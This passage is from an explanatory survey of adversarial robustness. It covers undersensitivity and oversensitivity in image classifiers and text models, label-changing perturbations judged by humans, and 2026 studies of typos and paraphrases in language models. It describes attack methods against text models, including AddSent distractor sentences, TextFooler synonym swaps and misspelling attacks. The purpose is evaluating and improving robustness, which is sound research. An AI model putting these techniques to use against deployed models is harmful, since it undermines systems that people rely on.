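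The effect requires fairly high noise rates, which natural datasets may not have. Peters and colleagues leave open whether errors in ordinary text push language models towards undersensitivity in the same way.

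## Image experiments with human judges

An image is a list of numbers, so researchers can measure how far apart two images are. Many have trained models to give the same output after any change below a chosen size, assuming that such changes never alter the true label. Experiments with human judges have shown that this assumption sometimes fails, and that models trained this way can become undersensitive.

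### Training a model to withstand small changes

In a greyscale image, each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let Δ be the list of changes to the pixels. Researchers commonly measure its size in three ways:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images.
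- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that change.

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, on one of these measures, is at most a radius ε. A common ℓ∞ radius is 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. For small colour photographs, a common one is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale that image files use.

The most successful defence against norm-bounded adversarial examples is adversarial training, which chooses the model's weights to minimise

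average over training images of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + Δ), y ) ]

Here y is the recorded label of the image x, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. For each training image, the method searches for the change within ε that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so most researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a small random change. In each round, it moves every pixel a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, then brings any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back to that limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten rounds per image, so a training step takes about nine times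 as much compute as an ordinary one.

The label y in the formula stays the same however Δ changes the image, so if a change within ε turns a 3 into a 5, adversarial training teaches the model to keep classifying the image as a 3.

### Changing an image while its scores stay fixed

Networks can be undersensitive without any adversarial training. A classifier computes a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score. Most networks discard information in the process, so nobody can reconstruct the image from the scores. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, which discards nothing. It turns the d numbers of an image into d other numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. A few of the output numbers, one per category, are the scores, written z_s. The classifier does not use the rest, the "nuisance" variables z_n.

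The team took the scores of one image A and the nuisance variables of another image B, and ran the network F backwards on the combination:

x′ = F⁻¹( z_s from A, z_n from B )

The network necessarily gave x′ exactly the same scores as A, but x′ looked like B. On MNIST, the researchers could pair almost any digit with any set of scores. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they could replace the object in the picture without changing any of the 1,000 probabilities. The network was reasonably accurate, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two standard networks. A gradient-based search for images with matching scores found the same failure in ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

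The evidence that the true label had changed was how the sample pictures looked, not ratings from a panel of judges. The changes also had no size limit, and x′ closely resembles B, so it is equally an adversarial example for B. But the failure also appeared on the two-spheres task, where geometry determines the true label, so nobody has to judge a picture. A network that classified the points with 100% accuracy gave the same output when the researchers moved a point from the inner sphere to the outer one.

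Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, which penalises a model for giving the right category a low probability. Their argument uses mutual information, I(y; x), which measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about the label y. Because the network discards nothing, the information in the image divides exactly into two parts:

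I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The first term is the information the scores give about the label, and the second is the information the nuisance variables add once the scores are known. Cross-entropy training raises only the first term. When the scores already predict the training labels, the loss gives no incentive to use other evidence, such as the rest of a digit's shape. The MNIST network's nuisance variables still contained that evidence, since a second classifier that used only those variables was more accurate than the original.

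The same information can also be written as I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n). If the nuisance variables z_n contain no information about the label y, the scores z_s must contain all of it. The team therefore added a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, and trained the network to make those predictions fail. After this training, swapping the nuisance variables changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

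The researchers measured the benefit by giving each MNIST training image an extra clue, either one pixel whose position revealed the digit or a background texture specific to that digit. At test time they removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. Ordinary training produced networks that relied on the clue and made little use of the digit itself.

| Network and training | Errors without the pixel | Errors with shuffled textures |
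|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of almost 38 points comes from comparing the new loss with a different kind of network. For the invertible network itself, the gains are 22 and 14 points. The new loss helps, but the model still misclassifies a third of its digits when one pixel is removed, so it still relies heavily on that clue.

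### Why one radius cannot prevent both failures

These experiments left open whether undersensitivity also occurs within the small radii that researchers use for adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues took up this question in 2020. For each image x they define ε\*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives it a new true label:

ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a category other than O(x) }

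The researchers call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if, for every x, all inputs with the same true label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Images that cannot be labelled do not count as a category here. Simple norms are not aligned. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 size 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

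Suppose that x is an image for which the distance is misaligned. Let x₂ be its nearest neighbour with a different true label, at distance ε\*(x). Because of the misalignment, some x₁ has the same true label as x but is at least as far away as x₂. There are then two cases:

- If the training radius is smaller than ε\*(x), x₁ lies outside it. Training on x does nothing to stop the model from changing its output at x₁, so the model may be oversensitive.
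- If the radius is ε\*(x) or more, x₂ lies inside it. A model that achieves the training goal gives x₂ the same label as x, so it is undersensitive.

The model is certainly undersensitive in the second case but only possibly oversensitive in the first, because it may have learned from other images how to classify x₁. The value of ε\*(x) also differs between images. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that attacks could change the apparent category of low-contrast photographs at radii that left high-contrast ones recognisable.

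An aligned distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance and one correctly labelled example of each category, a classifier could label every new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example, because each input is closer to the example from its own category than to any other. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs that it puts in the same category and 1 between all others. An imperfect distance can still be more useful than a norm.

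This trade-off comes from the training goal and not from classification itself, because the oracle has neither failure. The paper's title nevertheless calls the trade-off fundamental. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, points out that even simple models can avoid it. In a linear model, which multiplies its input by a matrix, oversensitivity depends on how far the matrix stretches the input in the direction it stretches most, and undersensitivity depends on how far it stretches the input in the direction it stretches least. In general, these two amounts are independent.

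### Altered digits and 40 judges

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only image collection on which models had achieved strong robustness within large radii. They took 100 random test images and used a program to look for small changes that would turn each digit into another.

For each test image, the program took training images of other digits and rotated, shifted, sheared or resized them slightly, which should not change the digit shown. It picked the result closest to the test image. In the ℓ0 version, it grouped the pixels that differed substantially between the two images into clusters and tried copying different combinations of clusters into the test image. For example, adding a few strokes could turn a 3 into a 5. A generative model, a network trained to produce digits, estimated which result looked most like a real digit. The successful changes altered 26 of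 the 784 pixels on average. In the ℓ∞ version, the program moved each pixel's value towards its value in the other digit's image by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The team counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label.

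| Change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The judges were reliable. All of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. However, the paper's account of the ℓ0 result contains an arithmetic error. It reports 55 images with a new label, 34 that kept the old one and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107 instead of 100.

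The gap between 37% and 88% shows that the program failed to find label-changing neighbours within 0.4 for many images that have them, so a low success rate for an automated search is poor evidence that a radius is safe.

The team then gave several models the altered images that most judges had relabelled and counted how often each model's output matched the new label. The second column below gives the models' accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples.

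| Model | Adversarial examples, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | New labels, ℓ0 changes | New labels, ℓ∞ 0.3 | New labels, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 radius 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust model, including two that the table leaves out, agreed with people less often than the standard network did. The standard network itself missed two thirds of the label changes at radius 0.3. The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. At radius 0.3, for example, only 21 of the program's images met the 70% criterion.

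Binary-ABS turns every pixel fully black or fully white before classifying the image. This removes most small changes in brightness, which protects the model from adversarial examples. But Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the same step can make an altered image that people read as a different digit identical to the original, so no later processing can distinguish them.

Training with radii smaller than 0.3 and 0.4 reduced the harm but did not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues trained models with radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people improved as the radius shrank, but even models trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than the standard network. The harm also extended beyond the training radius. A model trained at 0.2 was more undersensitive than the standard network to changes of 0.3 and above. Protection against adversarial examples does not extend in this way.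 The model trained at 0.3 was 92% accurate at that radius and 7% accurate at 0.4.

### A certified model

PGD may miss the worst change, so some researchers instead prove that no change within ε alters a model's output on a given image. Another group published a model certified this way in 2019, with guaranteed accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set for every ℓ∞ change up to 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this model on all 100 of the program's altered images at that radius, whether or not people had relabelled them. Its output matched the original test label on 96% of them but the judges' label on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

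One would expect these results from a model whose output never changes when the true label does. The program changed the label of 37% of its images, and the researcher changed the label of 88% of the handmade ones, so 63% and 12% kept their old labels. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's output stays the same. The 87% accuracy figure also assumes that the true label stays the same.

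The guarantee covers every image within 0.4, natural or not, so images that people can read and the model gets wrong are a fair test of it, even if they do not belong to MNIST. The altered digits may not belong, because the makers of MNIST centred and straightened its digits. Tramèr and colleagues accept that even an infinitely large version of the collection might contain none of their altered images.

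### Overly robust features

These models can ignore changes that matter and still do well on the ordinary test set, partly because MNIST contains few, if any, pairs of similar images with different labels. A model can therefore give one output to everything within ε of each training image without contradicting any training label. This explains how the model fits the training images, but to do well on new images, it must also use some feature that predicts the label and that no change within ε can overturn.

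Tramèr and colleagues call a feature overly robust if it remains predictive under changes that alter the true label. One example is the number of bright pixels in an image. This number is a poor indicator of whether a digit is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and it remains predictive under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4.

They illustrate the idea with an artificial task that has two categories, −1 and 1. A hidden variable z takes either value with equal probability and determines the features of the input:

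- x₁ = z/2. The true label is the sign of x₁, so this feature alone settles the answer.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.
- x₃, …, x_{d+2} are random numbers from normal distributions with mean z/√d and variance k.

The higher the constant k, the less informative the other features are. In the world k is high, and with k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time. People who assemble a dataset tend to remove unusual examples, which makes incidental features more regular. The researchers represent this by setting k = 1 + α in the dataset, where α is small. If α = 0.1, x₂ matches z about 95% of the time. They also assume that a small share δ of the recorded labels are wrong, so x₁ does not predict the labels perfectly.

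The model that best predicts the recorded labels uses all the features and agrees with the oracle at least 1 − δ of the time, but it is oversensitive. Each of the d weak features has a weight of about 1/√d, so shifting all of them by about 1/√d adds up to a constant change, which is enough to reverse the output. These shifts are tiny when d is large, and they don't change x₁, so the true label stays the same.

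A second model uses only the sign of x₂. It is right at least 1 − α/2 of the time, and because x₂ is always −1 or 1, no change of up to 0.99 can reverse its output. By the usual test it is accurate and extremely robust. However, changing x₁ by just over 1/2 reverses the true label but not the model's output.

A third model, which used only the sign of x₁, would avoid both failures. Training on this dataset does little to favour that model, because x₂ predicts the labels almost as well as x₁ and withstands larger changes.

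Designers who know that some features should not matter can vary them at random during training, a method called data augmentation. In the artificial task, randomising every feature except x₁ would leave only x₁ to learn from. On MNIST, the researchers rotated and shifted the digits before adding the worst-case noise. The resulting models agreed with people more often on label-changing neighbours, but those trained with large radii still did worse than the standard network.

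### Training on both kinds of change

A more direct remedy is to train on label-changing neighbours with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues did this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They made 500 altered digits with Tramèr and colleagues' program, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer as each digit's new label. They tested the models on 100 ordinary adversarial examples at radius 0.3 and 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

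| Training | Unaltered digits | Adversarial examples | Label-changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Standard, then label-changing neighbours | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing neighbours | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on one kind after the other made the model lose much of what it had learned first. Mixing the two kinds in every round gave the best balance, though the resulting model was not the best on either test. If a share ψ of the altered inputs are label-changing, the combined accuracy of the model trained on the mix is 71ψ + 79(1 − ψ). Rauter and colleagues calculated that this is higher than any other model's when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90.

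The labels had to come from people, because the standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9% when the team trained it with labels from the program.

None of the models beat the standard network's 80%, so the study does not establish that training on label-changing neighbours reduces undersensitivity in a standard network. With 100 test images, a result of 71% is uncertain by about nine points either way. The mixed training was unstable, and at one point it reached 87% on adversarial examples and 76% on label-changing neighbours. This suggests that stopping training at the right moment would help, but the researchers would need to confirm it on new test images. They used only 500 training examples from a single program, so it is unclear what a larger and more varied set would achieve.

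### Photographs

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off in photographs once models could withstand larger changes. Addepalli and colleagues found it on CIFAR-10 when they doubled the usual radius to 16/255. An attack at this radius can make a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still trains the model to answer "frog". With PGD, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

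Their alternative treats the two kinds of change differently at large radii. In one training step, they search for a change that raises the loss but keeps the image perceptually similar to the original, as measured by a neural network, and train the model to keep its output the same. In the next, they drop the similarity requirement and let the output move partway towards the model's prediction for an even more strongly altered image. On a large network, this raised accuracy from 30.9% to 35.3% against attacks at 16/255 that tend to preserve the true label. It also raised accuracy at 8/255 from 56.2% to 58.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

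No people labelled the altered photographs during training; the model's own predictions replaced the oracle's. The main tests measured resistance to attacks, not whether the model's output changed when the correct label did. The results therefore show that relaxing the requirement for a constant output need not make a model more oversensitive, but not that it makes the model less undersensitive.

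Addepalli and colleagues also assumed that changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are imperceptible, but Bartoldson and colleagues later found otherwise. Attacks of this size fooled their best model on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered images. The team considered an image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid.

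Some of the invalid images showed nothing recognisable. In the other 39%, most judges and the model chose the same new category. The model had responded correctly to a label change, but the benchmark counted its answer as an error. When the researchers removed all 727 invalid images, the model's accuracy under attack rose from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The judges belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered originals, so the attack may not have caused every invalid image. Still, a model could score close to 100% on this benchmark only by giving the original label to images that people no longer recognise as members of that class.

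A larger study with outside judges found label-changing neighbours around many kinds of photograph. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online to sort pictures into nine animal categories after seeing each for a fifth of a second. The researchers limited changes to an ℓ2 size of 30, whereas two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People can still recognise an object after random changes of this size, and changes designed to fool a standard network hardly affected their judgements.

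When pictures contained changes designed to fool an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

The experiment confirms that a norm cannot separate harmless changes to photographs from those that alter the label. It also complicates the case against adversarial training. The network was adversarially trained with a radius of only 3, and its output changed in response to the same alterations that changed people's answers, although people needed them to be about twice as large. Adversarial training with a small radius can therefore make a network respond to features that people care about, even though training with a large radius on MNIST had the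 opposite effect.

Tests of undersensitivity on photographs give mixed results. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that works on ordinary networks. The method moves a source image, such as a goose, step by step towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence most quickly, then makes a small correction to keep the confidence high. The final image looks almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose.

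To see how far this insensitivity extends, the team blended the source image with pairs of these final images in varying proportions and recorded the network's average confidence in the source category.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 more confident in the source category across these blends, which points to greater undersensitivity. In DeiT-S, average confidence fell, but it was also lower on the source images. The final images for the adversarially trained DeiT-S kept visible traces of the source, so the method disguised the change less successfully. The changes were far larger than the radius of 4/255 used in training, and the team measured visual similarity by computer instead of asking people. The comparison therefore provides weaker evidence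 than the MNIST study about small changes that alter the label.

Recent work has continued to measure oversensitivity in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), adding text over a picture changed about 19% of one such model's answers (Qwen3-VL-2B). The paper also tested rotated pictures, and counted both kinds of change as preserving the meaning. Whether a rotation preserves the right answer depends on the question, because turning a picture upside down changes which object is on the left.

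## Text changes meant to preserve the correct answer

Noise added to a photograph can be too faint to see, but readers notice almost any change to a text, and changing a single word can reverse its meaning. Researchers who test text models for oversensitivity therefore cannot assume that a small change preserves the correct answer. They choose a kind of edit that normally does, apply it to many test items, and count the items the model gets wrong. The table shows the most common kinds of edit applied to the message "We have approved your refund."

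| Kind of change | Edited message |
|---|---|
| Distractor sentence | "We have approved your refund. Our supplier has denied ours." |
| Synonym | "We have granted your refund." |
| Misspelling | "We have aproved your refund." |
| Paraphrase | "Your refund has our approval." |
| Format | "WE HAVE APPROVED YOUR REFUND." |

The tester assumes that O(x′) = O(x) and copies the original label onto the edited text. The test's usefulness depends on how often that assumption holds.

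### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang's 2017 test, in which models answered "Jeff Dean" instead of "John Elway", used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a run of words from the paragraph. The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The best model at the time scored 84.7, and people scored 91.2.

Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing the paragraphs, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They added a sentence at the end instead. Their main program, AddSent, builds this sentence from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

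1. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the right one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other workers throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

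AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks one at random without querying the model. AddAny ignores grammar and searches for the ten words, from the question and a list of common words, that lower the model's score most. AddCommon does the same with common words only.

| Text added | Average F1 of the four main models | F1 of people |
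|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested |

Across all sixteen published models that Jia and Liang tried, AddSent lowered the average from 75.4 to 36.4.

The distractors almost never changed the correct answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 failures by hand and found only one distractor that a reader could take as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". People scored 13 points lower under AddSent, but the AddSent score uses the worst result from up to five versions of each item, and people are likely to make a mistake on one of the five anyway. With one randomly chosen distractor per item, they lost only 3.4 points.

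In 96.6% of the failures, the model took its answer from the added sentence. This supports Jia and Liang's diagnosis of "overstability", meaning that the models missed the altered details, such as "NBC" for "ABC", that made the distractor irrelevant. So a test in which the right answer never changes also revealed undersensitivity. The models did better on short questions, which fits this explanation because changing one word of a short question leaves the distractor with little overlap with it. For one model, 32.7% of the questions it still got right had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong.

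The AddCommon result fits less well, because the added words need not resemble the question and still lowered the models' scores by almost 30 points. The models were therefore also oversensitive to irrelevant text.

Jia and Liang then retrained one model on paragraphs with distractors, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

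### Synonyms chosen by similarity

TextFooler, a widely used attack program from 2019, changes the words of the input itself. It ranks the words by their importance to the model's output, then replaces the most important ones with synonyms until the output changes. It finds synonyms with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, arranged so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. The program measures closeness by cosine similarity:

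cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two words, each represented as a list of numbers, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. TextFooler accepts a replacement if its similarity to the original word is at least 0.5 and the whole text also stays similar enough, measured using a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. GeneticAttack, an older program, also swaps synonyms but searches with a genetic algorithm.

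In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether the edits made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserve meaning. They asked people to rate their agreement that the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

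One of TextFooler's successes shows how an invalid synonym distorts the result. The program changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", from a favourable review, to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's output changed from favourable to unfavourable. TextFooler counts this as an error by BERT, but most readers would probably call the new sentence unfavourable too, because "baffling" and "sappy" are complaints. If so, BERT responded correctly to a label-changing neighbour, and a model that still answered "favourable" would have passed the test by being undersensitive.

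Other successes are real errors by the classifier. Changing "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" also reversed BERT's output, although the review is still unfavourable.

Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected edits in which the grammar checker found a new error. The table gives the results for attacks on BERT.

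| Dataset | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter | Meaning preserved (1–5), original | Meaning preserved (1–5), stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

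With stricter thresholds, the attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because strict thresholds also reject good synonyms and leave the program fewer words to try. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that the grammar checker misses wrongly inflected verbs, and that the stricter attack still often succeeded by using ungrammatical word forms. It argues that the problem is how replacements are proposed, and that tighter limits cannot fix it.

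Ratings of whether a change preserves meaning are also only a rough guide to whether it preserves the label. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" spoils the meaning of the sentence but doesn't change whether the review is favourable. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell Early Modern English from Modern English.

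In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap, using 100 successful attacks, to test whether the swap preserved the label. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences the attack had constructed to be vulnerable to the swap. The 15% rate of change on the original sentences suggests that some of the changes are ordinary variation between readings. Even so, for a substantial minority of the supposed errors, people's view of the correct answer also changed.

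### Checking every item

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, a benchmark that combines 14 attack methods across five tasks: film-review sentiment, duplicate Quora questions and three kinds of entailment. Automatic filters kept only edits that fooled all three of the models under attack and, for word-level attacks, changed at most 15% of the words. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining item that an automatic method had produced, and the item entered the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

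Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the paper's generated examples before any annotator saw them, mostly because the examples failed to fool all three models or changed too many words. Of the examples that annotators did see, 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20–30% because they agreed on a new label. So 50–70% of the examples they saw could not be relied on to keep the original label. This breakdown differs from the paper's abstract, which states that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

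The filters may have raised that share. An edit that changes the true label will seem to fool every competent model, so keeping only edits that fool three models selects for invalid ones.

Misspelling words left the label much clearer than replacing them with synonyms did. The table gives the annotators' agreement before curation, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The TextBugger program misspells important words.

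| Task | Synonyms (TextFooler) | Misspellings (TextBugger) |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Quora duplicates (QQP) | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Question and answer sentence (QNLI) | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Models still did badly on the remaining items, so invalid labels cannot fully account for oversensitivity. DeBERTa, the best model tested, averaged 92.7 on the ordinary tasks and 60.9 on AdvGLUE. It scored 74.9 on the misspelled items and 65.1 on those from TextFooler. The AdvGLUE average is harder to interpret because it also covers questions that people wrote from scratch, some of which test negation or arithmetic. Wang and colleagues also chose the automatically generated items because they had fooled similar models, so the scores do not estimate how often an ordinary typing error causes a mistake.

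### Misspellings and current models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested newer models on four sets of questions covering reading, common sense and school mathematics. They altered 10% of the words in each prompt, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("expkains") or by swapping adjacent letters ("meltde"). For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um".

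| Model | Unaltered | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Adding fillers hardly changed the scores. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original text, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters.

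Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how words are split into tokens. A misspelling breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, while "um" only adds a familiar token. To rule out an effect of length, they padded some prompts with neutral words until they had as many tokens as the misspelled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% on the padded prompts and 69.4% on the original problems. It scored 64.2% with wrong-key typos, which fits their explanation, but 68.2% with swapped letters, which contradicts it. Their stronger evidence is an analysis of 4,160 examples, in which fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether a right answer became wrong.

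Part of the drop in GSM8K scores may come from marking correct answers to altered problems as wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that corrupted numbers account for most of the failures. A reader can see that "expkains" should be "explains" but cannot tell that "84" should be "48", and a problem about 84 apples has a different correct answer from one about 48.

### Rewording whole questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared changes in vocabulary with changes in grammar. The team used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite three benchmarks in two ways. In the lexical version, it replaced words with synonyms, under instructions to preserve the meaning and keep technical terms. In the syntactic version, it kept the words and rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive. The team then ran 23 models, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters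 (adjustable weights), on every version.

| Benchmark | Average drop, lexical | Average drop, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, clinical cases (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on abstract grammatical structure. Their example from MMLU suggests another explanation for part of the gap. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". The lexical version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Despite the instructions, it replaces the established names of theories with phrases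 that psychologists don't use. Someone who knew the subject could probably still find the answer, but the question would be harder. The syntactic version leaves all the options unchanged.

On SQuAD, where the team did keep the wording of the answer unchanged, the drops from lexical and syntactic changes were much closer in size. SQuAD is also a different kind of task, so this comparison is only suggestive.

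The paper also reports that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop, but less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU result is weak evidence about robustness, because a model can only lose accuracy on questions it was answering correctly. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. The four Gemma 3 models that score above that level have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Their drops rise with size from 2.7 to 9.5 points, but each model lost between 18% and 20% of its accuracy above guessing. In the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 9.7 points and the 235-billion-parameter model lost 9.4, although the larger one started with much higher accuracy.

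More tightly controlled rewording can have no measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied whether models attend to a living being before an object. The researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts while keeping every number, physical detail and option. Two judges both accepted 262 of the new versions, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they read themselves. Overall choice rates did not shift reliably in any of the four models tested, though individual choices may still have changed in both directions. The study tried only one rewording of each prompt. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that most paraphrase tests choose rewordings for fidelity and variety, without searching for the ones that expose a model's weaknesses.

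### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied a wide range of edits to standard benchmarks and tested two commercial models and six with downloadable weights. They grouped the edits into four categories:

- Word-level edits include typing errors, deleted function words, and split or merged words.
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or empty lines before and after the question.
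- Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.
- Paraphrases come from GPT-4o.

For each category, the table gives the drop in accuracy under the most harmful edit, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
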